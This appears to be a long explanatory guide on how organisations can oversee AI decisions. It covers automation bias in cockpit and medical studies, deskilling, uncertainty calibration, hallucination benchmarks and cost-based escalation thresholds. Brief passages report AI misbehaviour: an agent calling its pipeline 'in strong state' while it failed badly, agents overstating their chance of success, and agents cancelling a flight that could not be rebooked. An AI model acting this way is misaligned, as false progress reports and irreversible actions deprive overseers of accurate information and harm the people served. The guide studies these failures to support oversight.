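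*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between tasks and calculates which has the lowest. In the model, the best pattern of checking is the same however reliable the automation is. By this standard, people in an earlier experiment whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas we would expect them to get worse if growing trust had caused the poor monitoring.

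Defenders of related concepts, such as trust and mental workload, reply that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance. There has also been some progress on theory. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model of how monitoring declines under automation and recovers when the operator temporarily takes back control. Such a model makes predictions that could be proved false, which answers part of the second objection.

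The experiment measured how many failures people caught, 33% in one condition and 82% in another, so its finding holds whether or not "complacency" is the right word. The critics' point matters more after an accident, when calling the reviewer complacent can end an investigation before anyone asks how many other tasks the reviewer had, or whether they had enough time to check the case properly.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

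The cockpit experiments measured omission errors, but the best-known medical evidence is about commission errors. It comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

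Inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers misclassified more than half of the images that the AI had labelled wrongly.

The experiment has several limits. Readers saw a suggestion with every image, so we don't know how many of the same images they would have misread alone. Only five of the 27 readers were very experienced. Choosing the wrong category doesn't always mean missing a cancer. The readers also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answer. Almost a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate. It isn't clear how this affected the results, but frequent errors may have made the readers more suspicious than they would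 be of a real product, in which case the experiment understates the problem.

In a study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below what they achieved without AI, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026). Correct advice made an accurate decision more likely "by a factor of ten", which presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold. Liu and colleagues also report that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

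The same problem can arise when physicians get written diagnostic advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to see either sound advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors in three of six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Those who saw only sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It does suggest that a substantial course isn't enough to protect people, which is what we would expect if the attentional account is right.

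Doctors can also trust an AI too little. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access would probably have done better if they had deferred to it more often. More recently, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, and reported a sign of over-reliance. Doctors seem to be capable of both under-trusting and over-trusting similar technology, perhaps depending on when the advice arrives and how easily they can test it.

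Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, a chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments and wrote a referral report for the specialist. The researchers checked the physicians' notes for copied AI content and detected none. This is only indirect evidence about over-trust, because a doctor can adopt a chatbot's conclusion and write it up in their own words. These doctors could also ask the patient the same questions again, whereas someone who reviews insurance claims from an AI's summary has to open the file to check it.

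The largest test comes from breast screening, where the Swedish MASAI trial randomised more than 100,000 women. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Screen-reading work fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would include many missed at screening, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76). Radiologists may well have followed some wrong AI readings, but any harm from this was smaller than the benefit. An organisation deciding whether to use AI at all should give this trial more weight than an experiment in which a quarter of the advice was wrong. The experiment is more useful for judging whether radiologists would catch the AI's mistakes, which MASAI wasn't designed to measure.

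### Rare errors are easy to miss

People overlook rare things even when no machine has given them an answer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, a pattern known as the *low-prevalence effect*. As tools became rarer, people gave up searching sooner, presumably because giving up had nearly always been correct.

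Some of these misses may have been mistaken key presses rather than failures to see the target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But in later experiments by Wolfe's group with harder images, including simulated baggage X-rays, people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves. The effect also occurs among professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added known cancers to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancers were rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When half of the cases in a test session were cancers, radiologists missed 12%.

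The low-prevalence effect occurs after a reviewer has opened a case and started to look, whereas the cry-wolf effect leaves cases unopened. It also differs from complacency. In the cockpit experiment, people whose computer missed seven faults in every block caught a smaller share of those failures than people whose computer missed a varying number, averaging four and a half. The first group had more failures to find, so rarity can't explain why they caught a smaller share.

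A better AI can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors. In the invented queue of 1,140 cases, 14% contain an error. Suppose the reviewer opens every case and misses 15% of the errors, or 24 of the 160. The developers then improve the AI so that only 4% of the queue contains errors, but the reviewer's miss rate rises to 25%, or 10 of the 40. Including errors that were never escalated, the number that take effect each day falls from 64 to 20. Improving the AI is still well worthwhile, and the improvement is large enough that this conclusion doesn't depend on the miss rates, which are guesses loosely based on Wolfe's results. But it would be a mistake to assume that a reviewer who caught 85% of errors before the improvement still does.

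The supervisor who spot-checks unescalated cases has a harder job, because about one in 220 of them contains an error, a lower rate than any the volunteers in Wolfe's experiment faced. A run of clean spot checks is therefore weaker evidence that the AI is working than it seems.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer who overrules an AI needs to be able to judge the case without it. Doctors in four Polish centres may have lost some of that ability after they began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres adopted it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

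The comparison wasn't randomised, so other changes could explain part of the fall. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have been different, or the doctors busier. AI also helps while it is switched on. Sánchez cites randomised trials in which it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If both findings are right, AI benefits patients while it works but leaves them worse off than before when it doesn't. The second effect is the worrying one for oversight, because a reviewer's independent judgment matters most when the AI is wrong.

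Short spells of automation don't seem to erode skill. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between doing a cockpit task by hand and leaving it to the computer for ten minutes. People showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the task back. With six people in each group and a few short cycles, the experiment is weak evidence about months of routine use, but it suggests that any loss of skill takes time to develop.

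Later reviews haven't settled how large the problem is. In October 2026, Sánchez still had only the one before-and-after study of colonoscopy as evidence of lost skill, and concluded that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. Liu and colleagues distinguish *deskilling*, in which experienced clinicians lose an ability, from *never-skilling*, in which trainees use AI before they have acquired it. They cite studies linking frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, particularly among early-career trainees, but this correlation could also arise because weaker trainees rely on AI more.

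Never-skilling is plausible, and it may be the more serious problem for escalation. Today's reviewers mostly learned their work before AI took over the routine cases. Their successors may see little except the difficult cases the AI passes on, with its suggested answer already filled in. They would then have to recognise an abnormal case without having judged many normal ones themselves.

### Signs of over-trust

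The best sign that reviewers trust the AI too much is that they agree with it as often when it is wrong as when it is right. The inexperienced readers in the mammography experiment came close to this. They accepted correct suggestions about 80% of the time, and when the suggestion was wrong, they failed to choose the right category about 80% of the time. If nearly all of those failures came from accepting the wrong suggestion, the readers' approval gave almost no information about whether the AI was right.

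The overall approval rate becomes a weaker sign of over-trust as the AI improves. Suppose two reviewers work through the invented queue. Both approve 98% of the AI's correct answers, but the careful reviewer approves only 20% of its wrong answers and the over-trusting one approves 98%. Their overall approval rates are 87% and 98%, a difference a manager would probably notice. If the AI improves until only 4% of the queue is wrong, the rates become 95% and 98%. The two reviewers now look almost the same, although the over-trusting one still approves nearly five times as large a share of the wrong answers.

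To tell them apart, a team has to find out which of the AI's answers were wrong. Sometimes a later biopsy result or successful appeal shows this. Otherwise, the team can have a specialist judge a sample without seeing the AI's answers, or plant known errors in the queue. Cases that an AI gets wrong may also be hard for people, so reviewers who agree with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake on their own. The fairest comparison is with reviewers who judged the same cases without AI. If they also get most of the cases wrong, the cause is difficulty rather than trust.

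As with alarm fatigue, very short review times can reflect either habit or experience. They are most suspicious when mistaken approvals were as quick as correct ones, because a reviewer who is examining the cases should slow down at least sometimes when something doesn't fit.

Reviewers who trust the AI too much also tend not to use evidence that is independent of it. Software can often record whether a reviewer opened last year's scan, the original contract or the raw log, or read only the AI's summary. A reviewer who never opened a document can't have weighed it, though opening it doesn't prove that they did. Written reasons that repeat the AI's wording are another clue. Since people defer more when an answer is harder to check, a team should look first at the cases where checking takes the most work. A reviewer who always opens two-page letters may still approve a two-hundred-page file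 from the AI's summary alone.

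## Check that the AI's uncertainty predicts its errors

Even an alert and sceptical reviewer can correct only the errors that reach the queue. The signal in the invented example flags 80% of the AI's errors, but many real signals are much worse. An organisation can measure how good its own signal is only by testing it on cases with known correct answers.

### Where the signal comes from

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. Software can combine these *output probabilities* into a score for the whole answer. This takes little computation, but many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities. The score also measures how likely the model was to produce those words, which is different from how likely the answer is to be true. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI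 Collaboration*, studied an AI that picked out puzzle pieces from a human partner's descriptions. Its output probabilities averaged 0.97, but only 53% of its choices were right.

A second method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Better versions group the answers by meaning, so that two wordings of one answer count as agreement. This works without access to the model's probabilities, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. It also measures only consistency, so it can miss errors when a model has learned a false fact and repeats it in every answer.

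The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but its reply is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. Small models are especially poor at reporting their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, and that their output probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence does.

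A model's internal activity may predict its errors even when its stated confidence does not. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated indicator of accuracy in models' internal activity, but it was almost unrelated to the pattern behind their stated confidence. Using this indicator requires access to the model's internals.

An AI's statements of confidence are no more reliable in words than in numbers. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a run in which an AI agent doing machine-learning research wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method was scoring about 17, against 3,395 for the standard method.

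A separate model can also score each answer or action for risk. It may catch a mistake that the first model made confidently, but it also misses some errors, and it may miss the same ones as the first model if the two were trained on similar data. For agents, the score often reflects how much harm an action could do rather than how likely it is to be a mistake, so an error that looks harmless can get a low score.

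*Conformal prediction* turns a score into a set of possible answers. Suppose an insurer's AI sorts claims into five types. The insurer takes 1,000 past claims whose type it knows, looks up the probability the AI gave to each claim's correct type, and finds the value that 90% of these probabilities exceed, say 0.15. For each new claim, the software lists every type with a probability above 0.15. If the new claims resemble the old ones, the list will include the correct type about 90% of the time. Claims with one type on the list are processed automatically, and claims with several go to a person.

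The 90% is an average over all claims, so more than 10% of the unreviewed claims could be wrong. If 800 of 1,000 claims have only one type on the list and so go unreviewed, all 100 failures could be among them, an error rate of 12.5%. The guarantee also no longer holds when the mix of claims changes.

### Calibration is not enough

*Calibration* is how closely an AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated AI gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. *Discrimination* is the extent to which wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. The table compares three hypothetical signals for an AI that gets 800 of 1,000 cases right.

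| Signal | Confidence given | Calibrated? | Errors caught by escalating the 300 least confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% for every answer | Yes | About 60 of 200 |
| Inflated | 99% for every right answer, 90% for every wrong one | No | 200 of 200 |
| Graded | 95% for 700 answers (665 right), 45% for 300 answers (135 right) | Yes | 165 of 200 |

The flat signal is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting. It gives every answer the same confidence, so the organisation would have to pick its 300 cases at random. The inflated signal sorts perfectly, even though it gives 90% confidence to answers that are always wrong. Someone who noticed the pattern could correct it by treating 90% as "wrong" and 99% as "right". Rescaling the flat signal would only replace one constant with another.

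The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, we sort the *n* answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers *n_b* in its bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in bin b − share right in bin b|

The flat and graded signals both have an ECE of zero. The inflated signal has an ECE of 0.17 if its two confidence levels fall in the same bin and 0.19 if they don't, so ECE depends partly on how we draw the bins.

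A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the flat signal, 0.83 for the graded one and 1 for the inflated one.

The *risk-coverage curve* is closer to what an organisation wants to know. It plots *risk*, the error rate among the cases the AI handles alone, against *coverage*, the share of all cases it handles alone. With the graded signal, risk is 20% at full coverage and falls to 5% at 70% coverage, when the 300 doubtful cases go to a person. With the flat signal, risk stays at 20% however many cases people review. A smaller area under the curve is better, but the area also depends on how often the AI is wrong, so comparing two signals is fair only on the same cases.

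Calibration still matters when a rule treats the AI's confidence as a probability, for example by weighing the expected harm of an error against the cost of a review. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model passes a task to a stronger one when its estimated chance of success makes that worthwhile. The paper's simulations confirmed that this method fails when the estimates are badly calibrated.

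### How current models do

The simplest uncertainty signal is a refusal to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of non-correct responses that were wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. If refusals go to a person, this rate is roughly the share of the model's failures that nobody would see.

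In late 2026, the rate varied widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The rate leaves out the questions the model gets right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of answers are wrong. The firm's net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so we can work out roughly what four of the models do with 100 questions.

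| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Fable guesses at a slightly higher rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it recalls more facts correctly. Argon gives very few wrong answers but leaves half the questions for someone else to answer. An organisation with few reviewers might prefer Fable, and one where unseen errors would do serious harm might prefer Argon. The test covers only factual recall, so the ranking could be different for reading contracts or scans.

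Artificial Analysis (2025) blames the guessing on tests that reward right answers but don't penalise wrong ones, which gives developers a reason to train models to attempt every question.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence by asking 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%. The best models scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester.

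The Brier score mixes calibration, discrimination and accuracy. In the earlier table, the flat signal scores 0.160 and the inflated signal 0.162, even though the flat signal can't sort cases and the inflated one sorts them perfectly. A good Brier score is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that a threshold would work.

A real experiment also produced a flat signal. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), eight models faced 2,000 trivia questions and could either answer or give up points to use a stronger model's answer. A simple outside rule that compared expected scores earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. But a rule that used only each model's average accuracy did as well as one that used its confidence on each question. After calibration, one model's confidence was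 0.516 on every question.

In another task, You and colleagues penalized requests for help so heavily that a correct answer from an expert scored less than a wrong answer the model gave alone. Seven models still asked for help between 21% and 94% of the time, so a request for help is weak evidence that a model needs it.

Agents that carry out long tasks often have the opposite fault. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from 300 programming and database tasks and let agents question a simulated human. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had complete information, but 39% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. It asked about 61% of the missing details, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex's questions were about as relevant, but it asked about only 14% of the gaps.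 Training can improve this. A smaller model got better at both asking and solving when the researchers rewarded it for well-aimed questions.

Agents also overestimate their success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Predictions made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agent had more information by then. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

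Some agents notice a problem only after they have acted. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One version of each task was safe to carry out, and the other had a single change that should have made the agent stop or ask. The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in fewer than half. In one failure, agents cancelled a traveller's flight and only then found that they couldn't rebook it. The ability to stop was largely independent of general skill, so a more capable model won't necessarily be better at it. The newest models may do better than the ones in these agent studies, but that needs to be tested rather than assumed.

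### Confident errors

The worst weakness of an uncertainty signal is the *confident error*, a wrong answer with a low uncertainty score. No reviewer sees these errors, and finding them by moving the threshold takes many extra reviews. In the invented example, 40 errors a day remain among the 8,860 unescalated cases. If those errors have uncertainty scores similar to those of the correct answers, catching half of them means escalating half of the cases. That is 4,430 extra reviews to find 20 errors, or about 220 reviews per error, compared with seven in the original queue.

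Confident errors are common because the answer and the confidence usually come from the same reading of the case. If a model confuses two customers with similar names, it can open the wrong account and still report high confidence. In the puzzle experiment, when Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, the AI's error rate rose from 0% to 77% and its uncertainty rose too. When they added look-alike pieces, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% but the uncertainty barely changed. Testing only with vague instructions would have made the uncertainty signal look reliable.

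A separate risk model can have the same problem. On Turan's 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, the guard had to escalate nearly every safe action to catch every dangerous one. The area under its risk-coverage curve was 0.374, compared with about 0.66 for a random score, since 83 of the actions were dangerous. The guard's score was therefore informative, but some dangerous actions scored as safe as the harmless ones.

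A second signal helps if it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose a new check flags half of the 40 remaining errors and 2% of the unescalated right answers. Reviewers then check 196 more cases to find 20 errors, or about ten cases per error. If the new check mostly misses the same errors as the first signal and flags only four of the 40, reviewers check 45 cases per error. The most independent checks use information that the AI didn't produce, such as whether an invoice adds up or whether code passes its tests.

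Agreement between different AIs can serve as a second signal. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied expert trivia teams that each had two AI teammates. When teams revised an answer based on the AIs' stated confidence, they were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 100% when they followed agreement between the two AIs. The 100% figure must overstate how reliable agreement is, because the AIs sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and teams then gave up a correct answer of their own more than 10% of the time.

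Randomly checking unflagged cases is a poor way to find errors, because only about one in 220 has an error. But it is the only way to estimate how many errors the AI makes confidently and to learn what kinds of case they come from.

The third remedy is to escalate high-stakes cases regardless of the AI's confidence. A bank might send every payment above a certain amount to a person, and a welfare office might do the same with every decision to stop a benefit. If 100 of the 10,000 daily cases meet such a rule and are otherwise typical, the rule adds about 89 reviews a day and finds an error every two or three days. It takes at least as many reviews per error found as lowering the threshold, but it directs them to the cases where an error would do the most harm. For AI agents, the rule has to apply before the agent acts, because some agents detect the problem too late.

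### Test the signal on your own cases

Published results can't show whether a signal works on a particular organisation's cases. The following check can.

1. Draw a random sample from all recent cases, including those the AI handled alone. A sample of escalated cases contains no confident errors by definition.
2. Establish the right answers without using the AI's, either from later outcomes or from a specialist who hasn't seen them. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 cases will contain only about 20 errors, so small differences between signals will mean little.
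3. Record the signal exactly as the live system produces it, with the same model, prompt and settings.
4. Group the cases by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. If the signal is consistently too high or too low, rescale it and test the correction on different cases.
5. Draw the risk-coverage curve, and compare it with one based only on the AI's average accuracy for each type of case. If the curves are about the same, the case-by-case confidence adds nothing.
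6. Read every wrong answer in the most confident tenth of cases and look for a shared cause, such as scanned documents or similar names. A shared cause can often become a rule or a second check.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for each important type of case, because a good average can hide one type on which the signal fails.

The result holds only for the model tested and the mix of cases in the sample. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI model and its successor. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, although on a revised set of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate varied with the effort setting, from 4% at medium to 11% at high. An organisation should therefore keep its labelled cases and rerun the check before it changes the model, the prompt or the settings. When the cases change because of a new form,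 a new group of customers or a new kind of fraud, it needs a fresh sample.

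## Set the threshold for escalation

A signal that predicts errors lets a team rank cases from most to least likely to be wrong. The threshold sets how far down that list people will review. Turan observes that teams usually choose the threshold by intuition, but they can calculate a reasonable value from a few estimates.

### Weigh the review against the error

Let *p* be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, *L* the loss from an uncorrected error, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the organisation pays *c* and the error survives with probability 1 − *d*, so the expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The review is worthwhile when

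p × d × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (dL)

Suppose a review costs $5 and an uncorrected error costs $500. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors, the cut-off is 5/450, so a person should see any case with more than a 1.1% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer catches only 20%, the cut-off rises to 5/100, or 5%. Weak reviewers therefore justify fewer escalations, even though a manager may want to send them extra cases to be safe, because each extra review prevents very little harm.

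Reviewers also overturn correct answers. If they do this to a share *f* of the correct answers they see, at a cost of *M* each time, the cut-off becomes

p > (c + fM) / (dL + fM)

If the reviewer who catches 90% of errors also overturns 1% of correct answers, at a cost of $500 each, the cut-off doubles from 1.1% to 2.2%. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends measuring these mistaken changes separately from the errors reviewers let through.

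Lonkar derives a similar cost rule and concludes that one confidence threshold can't suit every kind of error. If an AI drops a minus sign from a bank statement, a payment becomes a receipt, whereas a misspelt word in the payment's description may do almost no harm. If the spelling mistake costs $10, the 90% reviewer should check only when the chance of an error is above 56%.

The loss from an undetected error is usually the hardest number to estimate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated it for content moderation by projecting the business a company would lose when customers left over such errors. They calculated the cost of a review by multiplying review time by hourly pay, and it came to about 64% of the cost of an error. At that ratio, an answer is worth reviewing only if it has more than about a 64% chance of being wrong, even if the reviewer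 catches every error.

Their trained uncertainty signal escalated 148 of GPT-4o mini's judgements on a text test, less than half the 331 escalated by the cheapest simple signal, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38. But the cost formula adds the loss from every missed error and also subtracts the value of every caught one, which counts the same benefit twice. The published figures imply that each signal caught roughly 100 of the 150 errors. If we count each error once, the new signal's policy costs about $123, compared with $127 for trusting every answer, so escalation saves very little at those prices. The loss estimate also leaves out harm to people who see a violent post, and including it could justify many more reviews.

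When estimates of *L* vary, it helps to calculate the cut-off for the lowest and the highest. With the 90% reviewer, a loss of $100 gives a cut-off of 5.6% and a loss of $2,500 gives 0.2%. If that range is too wide, an organisation can instead set a maximum error rate for unreviewed cases and use the highest threshold that meets it. Even if a sample of *n* cases has no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), according to the usual approximation, which Lonkar gives. It takes about 600 cases with no errors to support a claim that fewer than 0.5% are wrong.

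### Chow's rule

The cost rule extends *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow derived in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) to decide when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Under Chow's rule, the system rejects a case when the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. The two rules are the same when the reviewer is perfect. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $500, the system answers alone only when it is at least 99% confident.

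*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible labels and a rejection cost of 0.2. The system chooses the positive label if its probability is above 80%, chooses the negative label if that probability is below 20%, and rejects anything in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so good calibration matters most near the cut-offs.

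An AI can also decide when to escalate, but it may not apply the rule. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight language models how accurate a type of prediction was, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. They estimated that GPT-5-mini would escalate half the time at 53% accuracy, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. Two other models would have escalated more than half of their cases even at 100% accuracy.

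The researchers also told some models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes a 75% chance of being correct the right cut-off for answering. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 76% of the time, or 87% with more reasoning. A small model trained on worked examples of the calculation was almost perfect, but dropped to about 84% without the accuracy figure. Newer models may do better, but ordinary software can easily compare a probability with a cut-off, so there is little reason to leave that step to the model.

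### Rare errors and a stricter threshold

*Bayes' rule* shows how the base rate affects the queue. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds that a flagged case is wrong = odds that any case is wrong × (share of wrong cases flagged / share of right cases flagged)

In the 10,000-case example, the odds that any answer is wrong are 1 to 49. The original policy is eight times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, so the odds that a flagged answer is wrong are 8 to 49, or 14% as before. Suppose a stricter threshold flags 60% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. It is 30 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, which raises the odds to 30 to 49, or 38%. If the AI later improves to 50 errors a day, the starting odds fall to 1 to 199, and even the stricter policy has a positive predictive value of only 13%.

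| | Looser policy | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations a day | 1,140 | 316 |
| Real errors among them | 160 (14%) | 120 (38%) |
| False alarms | 980 | 196 |
| Errors never flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Daily cost if reviewers catch 90% | $33,700 | $47,580 |
| Daily cost if reviewers catch 20% | $89,700 | $89,580 |

The costs include $5 for each review and $500 for each uncorrected error, but exclude needless reversals. With no review, the 200 errors would cost $100,000.

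With good reviewers, the looser policy costs much less than the stricter one, even though six out of seven of its flags are false and reviewers would surely prefer the stricter queue. The choice between the policies depends on the 824 cases that only the looser one escalates, of which 40 (4.9%) contain an error. That rate is well above the 1.1% cut-off for reviewers who catch 90% of errors. It is just below the 5% cut-off for those who catch 20%, which is why the two policies cost almost the same with weak reviewers.

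A low positive predictive value alone therefore does not justify raising a threshold. The low cost of the looser policy does not justify escalating everything either, because the remaining 8,860 cases contain only 40 errors, or 0.45%. The comparison assumes that reviewers are equally accurate with both queues. If the longer queue reduced their catch rate from 90% to below about 68%, the stricter policy would leave fewer errors.

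### The 70% estimate

A well-known estimate suggests that a diagnostic aid has to be about 70% reliable to improve its users' performance. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly improved performance, worsened it or made no clear difference. According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, the trend crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

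Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of a simple score. They estimated the crossover at 65% from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from one research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, there would have been no crossover to estimate.

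Individual results also conflict with a fixed minimum. In one visual search experiment, an aid that was right 67% of the time greatly improved performance, while some aids that were 60% reliable did serious harm in a flight simulation. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that a poor aid can do harm because people may keep depending on it when they would do better to ignore it. The paper puts the reliability below which an aid is worse than no aid closer to 75%. These estimates are a reason to test a weak signal before using it, but they don't justify approving every signal that reaches 70%.

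Reliability is also easy to confuse with positive predictive value. In these studies, reliability is the share of *all* cases that the aid classifies correctly, including those it correctly leaves unflagged. In the running example, the looser policy is 90% reliable and the stricter one 97%. A signal that never flagged anything would be 98% reliable, because 98% of the AI's answers are right.

Rein and colleagues found the same problem in software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. At its best settings, the software classified 96% of the aircraft pairs in one test correctly, but only about 20% of its alerts were correct. When they excluded the pairs that correctly received no alert, its reliability fell to 19%. The 96% figure depended on how many uneventful pairs they counted, and many of those pairs were too far apart to interest a controller.

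Across the studies reviewed, there was no statistically reliable link between an aid's positive predictive value (the share of its alerts that are real) and how much it helped. In one search task, an aid helped substantially although only 23% of its alerts were real. That supports tolerating some false alarms when errors have serious consequences. But most of the studies tested people who weren't experts, and many gave them only one task, so an aid may have helped them more than it would help a busy specialist.

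### Escalate where the person does better

The cost rule treats a reviewer as equally good at catching every error. In practice, a blurred scan that confuses an AI may confuse a radiologist too. *Learning to defer* is a machine-learning approach that takes this into account by predicting, for each case, how well the person would do as well as how well the AI would. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) gives the basic rule, which is to hand over a case when the person is more likely to be right than the AI. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes a cost for each handover, so the person has to be better by enough to justify it:

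AI's chance of error − person's chance of error > c / L

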